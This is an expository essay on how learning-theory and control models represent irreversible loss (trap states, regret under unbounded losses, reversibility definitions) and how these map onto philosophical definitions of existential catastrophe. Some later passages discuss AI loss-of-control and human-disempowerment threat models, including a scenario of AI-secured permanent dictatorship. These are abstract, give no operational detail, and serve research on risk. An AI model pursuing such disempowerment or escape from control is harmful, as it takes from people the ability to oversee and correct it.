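# How formal models of catastrophe represent irreversible loss, and where they differ from existential risk

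## What a model must specify before a loss can be called irreversible

Learning theory and control theory study agents that act repeatedly, with each action affecting the situation they face next. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a person. Much of the work in both fields assumes that the agent can make up for any mistake, given enough time. A smaller literature drops that assumption and often calls irreparable mistakes catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses the word in this sense and gives the example of a self-driving car crash, which no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for.

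Several formal models are meant to capture irreversible errors. Some let a single loss be arbitrarily large. Others contain trap states, which permanently lower what the agent can achieve, or impose safety constraints that the agent may never break. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure used in finance, averages the worst outcomes, and reachability analysis identifies which states an agent can still get to. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean roughly human extinction or a comparable destruction of humanity's prospects. The models differ a good deal in how they represent a loss that nobody can undo, and therefore in how close they come to this concept.

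### The decision process

Most of these models use the Markov decision process, or decision process for short. For a robot arm that sorts objects on a table, the states are the possible arrangements of the arm and the objects, and the actions are the movements the arm can make. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, a push near the edge might send an object to the floor one time in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. Each step also has a reward, such as 1 for sorting an object. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the standard definitions in full, which need only a few more terms.

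A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "never push towards the edge". The return is the total reward along one run, and the horizon, written T when it is finite, is the number of steps over which reward counts. An arm that sorts one object per step over a horizon of 1,000 steps has a return of 1,000. Models with an infinite horizon usually add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

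Two kinds of value matter for everything that follows. The value under the policy followed is the expected return from a state s, given what the agent will in fact do:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E stands for the average over chance. If an object lies on the floor and the arm's policy never reaches down, the value from there is 0. The best attainable value, V*(s), is the highest V^π(s) that any policy achieves. If the arm is long enough to pick the object up and carry on sorting, V* is almost what it was before the fall, even though V^π is 0. With a finite horizon the sum simply stops at T, usually without discounting, and both values then depend on how many steps remain.

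### Six test cases

Small examples show the differences between the models better than realistic examples do. In each case below, an ordinary state gives a reward of 1 per step, and an event occurs at the start.

1. Temporary setback: reward is 0 for 100 steps and then goes back to normal.
2. Single large loss: one step pays −999, and then reward goes back to normal.
3. Closed trap: reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does.
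4. Trap with a narrow exit: reward is 0, but there is a 1% chance, settled on entry, that a way out exists. If it does, it works after 100 steps.
5. Trap with an unused exit: reward is 0, although one available action would restore normality at once. The policy followed never takes that action.
6. Permanent plateau: reward stays at 1 forever, but a route to a state that pays 100 per step has closed. Only in this case did that route exist.

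The returns below are undiscounted. For case 4, they are averages, assuming the agent uses the exit whenever there is one.

| Case | Return, T = 1,000 | Return, T = 10,000 | Best attainable after the event, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1. Temporary setback | 900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 2. Single large loss | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3. Closed trap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
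| 4. Trap with a narrow exit | 9 | 99 | 99 |
| 5. Trap with an unused exit | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 6. Permanent plateau | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At T = 1,000 the single large loss and the closed trap have the same return. In case 2 the agent collects −999 once and 1 on each of the other T − 1 steps, for a total of T − 1,000, which at T = 1,000 is zero, the same as the trap. An evaluator who sees only the totals cannot distinguish an agent that had one large loss and then resumed earning from an agent that will never earn anything again. At T = 10,000 the totals are 9,000 and 0. Below 1,000 steps the totals rank the two cases in the wrong order. At T = 500, for example, the single loss leaves a total of −500, so the trap looks better.

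The argument does not depend on the figure of 999. For any fixed horizon T, a single step with a reward of −(T − 1) brings the total to zero, exactly as a closed trap does. But no finite one-off loss can match the trap at every horizon. One way to address this is to let the one-off loss grow without limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) does this by representing irreparable errors with rewards of unbounded size.

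### Size, permanence and impossibility of recovery

The word "catastrophic" tends to cover three properties at once. Size is the amount of reward lost to an event. Permanence means that the shortfall never ends on the course the agent actually takes. Impossibility of recovery is stronger than permanence, and means that no available policy would end the shortfall.

Case 2 has the largest one-step loss of the six, but the loss is neither permanent nor beyond recovery, because from the second step onwards the agent earns exactly what it would have earned anyway. In the closed trap the agent loses only 1 per step, the smallest per-step loss on the list, but the loss never ends and no action could end it. In case 5 the agent stays at 0 forever, even though a single action would have brought recovery at any point. A loss can therefore be permanent when recovery is possible, although a loss that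 cannot be recovered is always permanent. Permanence is a property of V^π, while impossibility of recovery is a property of V*.

No record of rewards, however long, is enough to tell case 3 from case 5, because both leave a string of zeros. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the underlying point more generally in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". It requires the agent to keep the ability to return, whether or not it ever does, whereas an ordinary reward function scores what happens. They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward ranks policies just as the instruction would, but that no single reward does so in every environment, except for degenerate instructions that do not really depend on what is possible. Whoever writes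 the reward would therefore have to work out beforehand which states allow a return, and usually nobody knows this.

Legal and policy texts differ in how they treat size and irreversibility. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" by size alone, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition can cover both damage that a community repairs in five years and damage that it never repairs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the AI company decides which dangers to track, lists severity separately from a criterion it calls "instantaneous or irremediable". Because of the "or", a harm that people feel immediately meets this criterion even if they can later repair it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*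 (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes irreversible harm from catastrophic harm more clearly, treating them as separate grounds for precaution, each with its own principle.

### Who could recover, over what horizon, and relative to what

Even when the three properties are separated, the claim "recovery is impossible" is incomplete unless it specifies who might do the recovering, with what means, how long they have, and what would count as recovery. Every model includes answers to these questions, though often only in its assumptions.

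The same physical event can be final or trivial depending on the means of recovery available. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) defines a state as irrecoverable if no sequence of admissible actions leads from it back to the starting conditions. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm moves objects on a table and cannot retrieve any that fall off. Moving the goals closer to the table's edge raised the share of irrecoverable runs from 10% to 95%. When a shelf was added just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no runs were irrecoverable. The share was also zero without the shelf when an outside reset returned the agent to the start at regular intervals.

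Shaik and Venkataraman label a state irrecoverable when a search in the simulator finds no way back from it. They call these labels conservative, which seems too generous, because the search can miss a way back and label a recoverable state irrecoverable. The labels are therefore good evidence that recovery is impossible, but not proof.

A model can represent outside help as an additional action. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds a reset action, in which a human operator restores the initial state with certainty and the agent receives no reward for that step. If the agent in the closed trap has this action, its return at T = 1,000 rises from 0 to 999, although the trap itself is unchanged. Such operators are common in robotics laboratories, but there is no obvious equivalent for humanity as a whole.

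A model must also specify how much reversal may cost and how certain it must be. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as weakly reversible if each possible outcome leaves a path back that may succeed. An action is strongly reversible if some policy is sure to get back eventually, assuming that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its possible outcomes. In the paper's example, a shopping program can undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1, whatever the outcome. Undoing an order that has shipped costs at least 12, made up of 10 to return the item, 1 to search for it again and 1 to put it back in the cart. Putting it back can fail if the item sells out, which sends the program back to searching, perhaps many times. The program is certain to succeed eventually, but the cost has no upper limit.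 Whether the order counts as reversible therefore depends on the user's budget and on how firm a guarantee the user wants.

Under these definitions, entering the trap in case 4 is not even weakly reversible, because the trap usually has no exit. Entry would still fail the test if an exit existed 99 times in 100, because the planning models that Canonaco and colleagues use contain no probabilities. A model that uses expected returns gives those two situations very different scores.

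A model uses a horizon in two ways, as the time over which it counts reward and as the time it allows for recovery. Over 100 steps, the temporary setback and the closed trap both have a return of 0, so the return doesn't distinguish them. Shaik and Venkataraman distinguish slow recovery from no recovery by labeling each recoverable state with a "recovery horizon", the smallest number of steps in which a recovery policy gets back, and leaving it undefined for irrecoverable states. Ordinary usage is looser. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so climate change threatens to be irreversible "at least for all practical purposes". It might not count as irreversible for purposes that extend over ten thousand years. Discounting complicates the matter further because it reduces the weight of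 late rewards without setting an end date.

Finally, a model must specify what the loss is relative to. As Sunstein points out, every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction: someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The −999 in case 2 is irreversible in this sense. The agent's future is intact, but the loss can't be undone. A useful definition therefore must specify what cannot be restored.

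Some definitions of irreversibility depend on which states can still be reached. Work on *safe exploration*, the problem of learning about an environment without doing damage, often starts from ergodicity, the condition that some policy eventually leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) bases its notion of safety on that condition, while noting that most physical systems do not satisfy it. But many one-way changes are harmless. *On Reward Structures* gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which is irreversible but unobjectionable. It instead counts a process as recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. The two standards agree in an example from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), where a robot arm pushes an object out of reach and can no longer get to the states with high reward.

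Comparing rewards still requires a benchmark. Sunstein adds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, may differ in kind from anything offered in exchange, while a decision process puts every gain and loss on a single scale. No choice of benchmark removes this difficulty. Even on a single scale, the benchmark can determine whether there is a loss at all. In case 6 the agent earns 1 per step before and after the event, so comparing its income with the ordinary state shows no loss. An agent that took the open route at the first step would have collected 1,000,000 by T = 10,000. Measured against that, the agent on the plateau forgoes 99% of the attainable reward, and no later action can recover it.

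## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Philosophers who write about existential risk face the same questions about recovery and lost value, but for a single agent, humanity, whose history runs only once. An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, so most of the difficulty is in defining the catastrophe. Philosophers have proposed several definitions since 2002, and the cases they use to criticize one another's closely resemble the traps and setbacks above.

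### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest proposal equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. The world also need not be worse if humans evolve into something else or other intelligent, sentient beings replace them, whether or not these successors live on Earth. Greaves therefore revises the proposal to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

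In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) takes "premature" to mean before technological maturity, the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. He calls it an existential success if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then perishes because of hard physical limits.

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction is still too narrow. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though the takeover did most of the damage. Greaves adds cases in which extinction comes no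 sooner. A nuclear war might leave a small population permanently at subsistence level, or climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

The earliest of the standard definitions comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which divided risks into endurable and terminal ones. People recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal one annihilates or irreversibly cripples them. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover, though it would be terminal for many of its victims. He defined existential risks as terminal risks that threaten humankind as a whole. His 2012 definition, now the most cited, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for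 desirable future development".

"Permanent" refers to duration and "drastic" to size, but Bostrom is less clear about whether a permanent loss must be impossible to recover from. One of his four classes, permanent stagnation, requires only that humanity survives and never reaches technological maturity. A civilization that could resume progress on any day but never does would therefore qualify, like the agent in case 5, the trap with an unused exit. Another class, flawed realization, does require that recovery be infeasible. In it, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which Bostrom explains as allowing only a small part of the attainable value and leaving nobody able to feasibly put things right afterwards. He probably had the stronger condition in mind for stagnation too, since he explains its badness by the destruction of humanity's opportunity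 to reach maturity. He also notes that survivors of a complete collapse might be expected to rebuild, so anyone who describes a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. This includes extinction, which destroys that potential. Ord describes the loss as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which may contain no humans, no civilization, or a civilization in some terrible form. His definition includes cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, as shown in passages collected in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, although *The Precipice* opens with a warning about mistakes from which humanity could never recover. He doesn't set an exact threshold, but requires that very little potential remain.

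Those passages also cover losses that nobody would notice. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, anything that locks in the present state, such as an irrevocable end to technological progress, counts as an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes the child no suffering at the time. Case 6, the permanent plateau, has the same form. Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to the point of no return. If people alive today all but lock in a disaster through climate change, the existential catastrophe happens today, even if the worst effects arrive centuries later.

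Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari points out a problem with equating potential with all the futures still open. Some of those futures contain genocide and mass suffering, and extinction rules them out too. Maheshwari suggests counting only the good futures, or saying that extinction is bad because humanity loses its positive potential. Both approaches require someone to judge how good the futures are, which can't be determined from a list of what remains possible.

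### A slight chance of escape

Five years before Ord's book, Cotton-Barratt and Ord described a harder case for definitions based on potential. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes an event that people should avoid for exactly the same reasons as the events it includes. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, as the definition requires.

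Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where value is whatever people care about and the expectation uses objective probabilities. Suppose the future is worth 10,000 before the takeover, 9,900 if people later escape the regime, and nothing if they don't. If the chance of escape is 1%, the takeover lowers expected value from 10,000 to 99. It is therefore an existential catastrophe at the moment it happens, whether or not people later escape.

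If the last chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 99 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this a second existential catastrophe because it removes most of the remaining value. The loss is only a hundredth the size of the first, and would have been minor before the takeover. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 99 to 9,900. They call this escape an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The takeover still counts as a catastrophe, even though a gain of similar size followed it.

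A definition based on fractions needs a threshold, and how much the choice of threshold matters depends on how value is distributed across possible futures. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* identifies the main defense of this rule as Dichotomy, the assumption that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific, very high value. If Dichotomy is right, any threshold between those two values sorts the possible outcomes in the same way. If the values of possible futures are spread more evenly, moving the threshold changes which losses count as existential.

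### Greaves's inequality

Greaves makes the expected-value approach precise. An event C is an existential catastrophe, for a given evaluator at a given time, if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α(E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

V is the value of the whole course of the world, and p is the probability distribution that the evaluator's evidence supports at that time. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. p_C and p_X are the distributions that result from supposing that C or X occurs. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the expected value lost if X happens, which Greaves uses to define the value of humanity's future. The threshold α is a large fraction, for which she suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too.

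Because the measure is a difference in value, it doesn't require deciding which world has a value of zero. Value that would exist without humanity, such as the pleasant lives of distant aliens, cancels out. In the test cases, extinction can be given a reward of 0 at every step, which makes it equivalent to the closed trap. Over 10,000 steps, starting from an expected value of 10,000, the trap then eliminates 100% of the future's value. The temporary setback removes 1% and the single large loss 10%, both well below either threshold.

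Greaves acknowledges that the yardstick works only if extinction would be enormously bad. Some moral theories give little weight to people who would otherwise never exist, and others give preventing suffering a very strong priority over happiness. On such views the bracket may be close to zero, so quite small losses would satisfy the inequality. Greaves leaves open what the yardstick should be in that case.

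The result also depends on how likely the event already was. In case 4, the trap with a narrow exit, the value after entry is 99. If entry was very unlikely beforehand, it removes about 99% of the future's expected value. If entry was already 95% likely, the expected value beforehand was only about 594, and entry removes 83% of that, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Once the evaluator knows that the event has occurred, supposing that it occurs does not change the expected value. So a permanent dictatorship that began in 2010, and that everyone has known about since, would not be an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence available in 2023. Greaves suggests judging it by the evidence available before it began.

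### After the fact or before it

A simpler definition leaves out probabilities and counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves considers this after-the-fact, or ex post, definition reasonable, but people living through a takeover could never be sure whether it qualified. If the regime unexpectedly fell after ten years, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe.

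The definition may also include too much. Helping someone across the road changes which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent dictatorship a century later. By the definition, the help would then have been an existential catastrophe. One response is to count only the harm that belongs to the event itself, but this would exclude the standard examples, since nearly all the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship comes after the event. Another is to require that the harm follow by a reasonably predictable route. Greaves thinks that anyone who accepts this requirement might as well use expected value, an ex ante (before-the-fact) measure.

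An ex ante definition must explain how an event "brings about" a change in expected value. Greaves starts from the existing probabilities and supposes that the event occurs. She can't rely on people's estimates changing over time, because extinction leaves nobody to revise an estimate and a dictatorship may be permanent without anyone noticing. There are two ways to suppose that the event occurs, and her case "Secret lock-in" shows the difference between them.

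Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms and has good reason for hope, but advanced AI has in fact made the regime permanent, which only its inner circle knows. Let D be the event that humanity discovers the regime is permanent. Before D, the evidence supports a 10% probability that it is. The future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 10,000 if it isn't, so the expected value before D is 9,000.

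The usual operation, conditioning, keeps only the possible worlds in which D occurs and rescales their probabilities. The regime is permanent in almost all of these worlds, so expected value falls to nearly 0, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers this result wrong, because the catastrophe happened at the takeover and D only reveals it.

Counterfactual imaging, which Greaves takes from work on causal decision theory, is instead based on what would be the case if D happened. It moves the probability of each world without D to the worlds that would have resulted if D had happened, and leaves unchanged whatever D would not have caused. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the 10% probability stays the same, and much of the probability moves to worlds where the evidence is misleading. Expected value remains 9,000, and D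 is not a catastrophe. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, but does not think the choice matters much in practice. Even if D counted as an existential catastrophe, spending resources to prevent it would be pointless, because people could hardly make the bad news less likely without also giving up the chance of good news.

Another way to avoid this problem is to use objective chances. An irreversible takeover lowers the chance of recovery whether or not anyone knows about it, and discovering it later does not lower that chance further. But these can't be the chances of fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1, so no event would ever change the future's expected value. The chances must come from a less detailed description of the world, such as the one President Kennedy presumably had in mind when he put the odds of war during the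 Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves sees no obvious way to choose the right level of description, and mildly prefers evidential probabilities.

The choice matters in case 4, where whether the trap has an exit is settled on entry but the agent doesn't know the answer. The future after entry is worth 99 if we judge it by the agent's evidence. If we use the chances once the matter is settled, it is worth 0 in 99 entries out of 100 and 9,900 in the remaining one. Two agents with the same evidence can then enter traps that look identical to them, and only one of the agents suffers an existential catastrophe.

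### Three readings of potential

Greaves uses these tools to test three possible meanings of "potential", the word Bostrom and Ord use. It could mean the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, or that expected value if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Each meaning has a counterpart in a decision process, and cases 4 and 5 are enough to distinguish them. The values below are for a horizon of 10,000 steps and a future worth 10,000 before the event.

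| Reading of potential | Counterpart in a decision process | Case 4, after the event | Case 5, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | Highest return on any run with a non-zero probability | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Expected value | Value under the policy followed, V^π | 99 | 0 |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as possible | Best attainable value, V* | 99 | 10,000 |

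If potential means the best future still possible, that future counts however improbable it is. Greaves argues that potential in this sense might never fall, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would make the definition depend on probabilities, since "realistic" here has to mean "probable enough".

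Her second objection uses a case without exotic physics, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a global regime is highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future has hardly changed, so on this reading almost no potential is lost. Greaves thinks the takeover is still plainly an existential catastrophe, because it shifts so much probability from very good futures to very bad ones. Case 4 has the same structure, since a single lucky run is worth 9,900 but the average over all runs is 99.

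Expected value gives the answer Greaves wants in both cases. V* does too in case 4, where no decision could get the agent out of the trap. The two measures differ in case 5, where the agent could leave at once but never will. V* is still 10,000, so if potential means V*, the event has destroyed none of it. Greaves rejects this reading, since many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because humanity isn't expected to act well. For example, nobody would maintain a totalitarian regime if everyone followed the best possible policy.

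The strength of this objection depends on whose actions are included. If the dictators belong to the "humanity" that acts as well as possible, the best course of action includes their resignation, and V* hardly falls. If the agent is the rest of the population and the regime is part of its environment, V* may be as low as expected value, and the takeover would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's argument therefore works better against V* for humanity as a single agent than against V* for a particular group with limited powers. Maheshwari's review gives a further reason for caution, which is that humanity has no procedure for making decisions as a group and may not be an agent at all.

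Expected value has its own drawback, which is that it doesn't distinguish a population that cannot recover from one that could but won't. Convergence Analysis separates the destruction of humanity's potential from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* makes a similar division and argues that a disappointing future would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, and about as likely. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, just means expected value, and that dropping the word would be less confusing. That seems right if the aim is to decide which events are worth preventing. But "potential" also referred to what people would still be able to do, which V^π doesn't represent.

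### A catastrophe that ends

Greaves's inequality does not require the loss to be permanent, as she shows with a deliberately unrealistic case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". A powerful sadist creates more people in the 21st century than are expected to live from 2200 onwards, and all of them endure lives of torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the expected loss is as great as the loss from extinction, and the episode counts as an existential catastrophe under the inequality.

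Case 2, the single large loss, does the same on a small scale. Its return over 1,000 steps equals the closed trap's, so the loss is 100% under an expected-value definition, even though the agent is back to normal at the second step.

Greaves suggests adding a condition of permanence. A loss is permanent only if, at every later time t, a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future from t onwards is missing. The sadist's damage is permanent in another sense, since it will always be true that the future as seen from the 2020s lost much of its value, just as Sunstein's tennis player never gets the afternoon back. But after 2200 nothing is missing, so the sadist's crime, however terrible, is not an existential catastrophe. Case 2 fails the test at the second step and the temporary setback fails it after 100 steps, while the closed trap passes it at every step.

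Her preferred definition includes this condition. An event qualifies if it permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with value measured relative to immediate painless extinction. The definition uses evidential probabilities, and it uses counterfactual imaging to determine what the event brings about.

A loss can be permanent in this sense even if recovery is possible. In case 4, given the probabilities at entry, the agent expects at most 0.01 per step instead of 1, so at least 99% of the remaining value is missing at every later time. The loss counts as permanent even though one agent in a hundred will escape. In case 5, all of the remaining value is missing at every later time because the policy never uses the exit. Greaves mentions that one could add a separate irreversibility condition, which would make the definition more informative but also more complicated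 and narrower in scope. She doesn't include it in her own definition.

### Separating the catastrophe from its permanence

Writers on AI risk have begun to treat the size of a disaster and the prospects of recovery as separate quantities. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, classify scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Only events that are both maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction, count as "strict" loss of control. However, the report uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so a large loss that people can repair and a smaller one that they cannot could end up in the same place on both axes. The report also finds that official definitions disagree about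 recovery. The International AI Safety Report describes loss of control as leaving no clear path to regaining it, whereas the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the separation in terms of probability. Their analysis, dated October 2026, distinguishes three permanent endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment. Disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, along with any realistic means of getting it back. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let E be the event that at least one of the endpoints occurs. Then

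P(E) = p_cat(1 − Q_cat) + P(E and not C).

Here p_cat is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q_cat is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if the catastrophe happens. With illustrative values of 10% for p_cat and 80% for Q_cat, the catastrophe contributes 2 percentage points to the risk of a permanent endpoint. The equation follows from the rules of probability. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of its terms.

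The last term covers permanent losses that involve no catastrophe. People might hand over more and more decisions to automated systems because the systems are more reliable, and each transfer might be sensible by itself. Over time, the institutions that let people revise these arrangements might stop working, even while humans kept formal authority and living standards remained high. If the probability of this were 1% in the example above, the total risk would be 3%, and an analyst who considered only disasters would miss a third of it.

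Q_cat, the conditional probability of recovery after a catastrophe, can mislead when read alone. Suppose that ten of 100 equally likely futures contain a catastrophe, and two of those ten end in permanent loss. Q_cat is then 80%. A new safeguard prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Three catastrophes remain, one of them permanent, so Q_cat falls to 67% even though the safeguard has halved the risk of permanent loss from catastrophes.

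Sienicki and Sienicki classify Greaves's case of a takeover with a small chance of recovery differently from Greaves herself. Under her definition, and under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, because of the expected loss. Sienicki and Sienicki regard an endpoint as something that either happens or doesn't, and treat a 99% chance of never recovering as uncertainty about which it will be. They insist that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date makes a collapse irreversible. An analyst who observes such a failure should report only that, and needs a further argument about why restoration would remain impossible to claim that the loss is permanent.

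## Regret when a single loss can be arbitrarily large

Greaves's inequality compares the world with and without an event. Learning theory usually compares two ways of acting instead, and calls the difference regret. In the simplest setting, an agent faces a new situation xₜ in each round t and picks an action yₜ, and its choices have no effect on later situations. If r(x, y) is the average reward for action y in situation x, the additive regret over T rounds is

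Reg(T) = Σ [max_y r(xₜ, y) − r(xₜ, yₜ)],

where the sum runs over all T rounds. Each term is the reward that the agent gave up by not taking the best action open to it in that round. Regret is sublinear if its expected value grows more slowly than T, so that average regret per round tends to zero as the horizon gets longer. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees aim for this.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds and each error causes a loss of 1. Its regret is 100, or 0.01 per round. If it makes no errors in the next 990,000 rounds, its average regret falls to 0.0001. The average also falls if the errors continue but become rarer. An agent that makes √T errors in T rounds makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds, so its average regret is 0.001.

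This works because losses are bounded. If no error can lose more than B, an agent with k actions can try each of them once and lose at most kB in total, and kB/T tends to zero as T grows, however large B is. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. The argument still holds if only the expected loss of each action is bounded, even when individual losses are not.

In this literature, an error is recoverable if a long enough run of good choices makes its effect on average regret per round negligible. This is a weak kind of recovery, because regret against the best action is never negative in any round, so total regret never falls. An agent that has given up 100 units of reward still has at least 100 units of regret a million rounds later.

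### Commit or abstain

Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut remove the lower bound on reward in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input (a list of n numbers that describes the situation) and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing runs a policy the agent already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The inputs come independently from a single unknown distribution.

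The input 0 stands for familiar conditions, in which committing earns more than 0, and distance from 0 measures how unfamiliar an input is. For a delivery drone that learned to fly in still air, the input might be the wind speed. Liaw and Plaut also assume that the reward for committing is Lipschitz in the input, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|r(x, commit) − r(x′, commit)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

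A slightly stronger wind can therefore make the drone's flight only slightly worse. Losses have no overall limit, but the loss on an input at distance d cannot exceed Ld. The agent sees only a noisy version of the reward it gets, so when it abstains, it learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

An algorithm that tries every action once will at some point commit without regard to the input. Liaw and Plaut's first theorem shows how costly this can be. Suppose that the average distance of an input from 0 is infinite, and that committing earns 1 − L‖x‖. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever the input, gets 1 − L‖x₁‖ when it could have had 0 by abstaining. Later rounds cannot reduce its regret, so

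E[Reg(T)] ≥ E[0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖)] = L·E‖x₁‖ − 1 = ∞.

The average distance can be infinite even when every possible distance is finite. For example, if the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average, which therefore grows without limit. With L = 1, half of all blind first commitments result in a loss of only 1, and about one in 500 results in a loss of more than 1,000. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first blind commitment does not help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability below 1.

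The theorem depends on inputs with such a heavy tail. If the average distance is finite, a blind commitment loses at most L times that average in expectation, which is small per round over a long horizon, as before. Liaw and Plaut ran simulations comparing their own cautious algorithm with a standard one over horizons of up to 500,000 rounds, with a reward of 1 − |x| for committing. The standard algorithm did well when the inputs followed a bell curve. When the inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which has an infinite average distance, its regret was enormous, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. Ordinary exploration therefore fails under unlimited losses only if the agent is likely enough to encounter very large ones.

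The second theorem shows that even a cautious agent can't avoid regret that grows linearly with T if every input lies at distance T from 0, so that a longer horizon also brings stranger situations. Suppose committing earns either 1 everywhere or 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for every input the agent will meet. The two possibilities agree at 0, and the agent can't tell them apart without committing. If both are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has an even chance of losing LT − 1 on its first attempt, while an agent that never commits has an even chance of forgoing a total of T. Expected regret is therefore at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, that is about 5,000, or 0.5 per round. A similar dilemma, the Heaven or Hell problem, arises with trap states.

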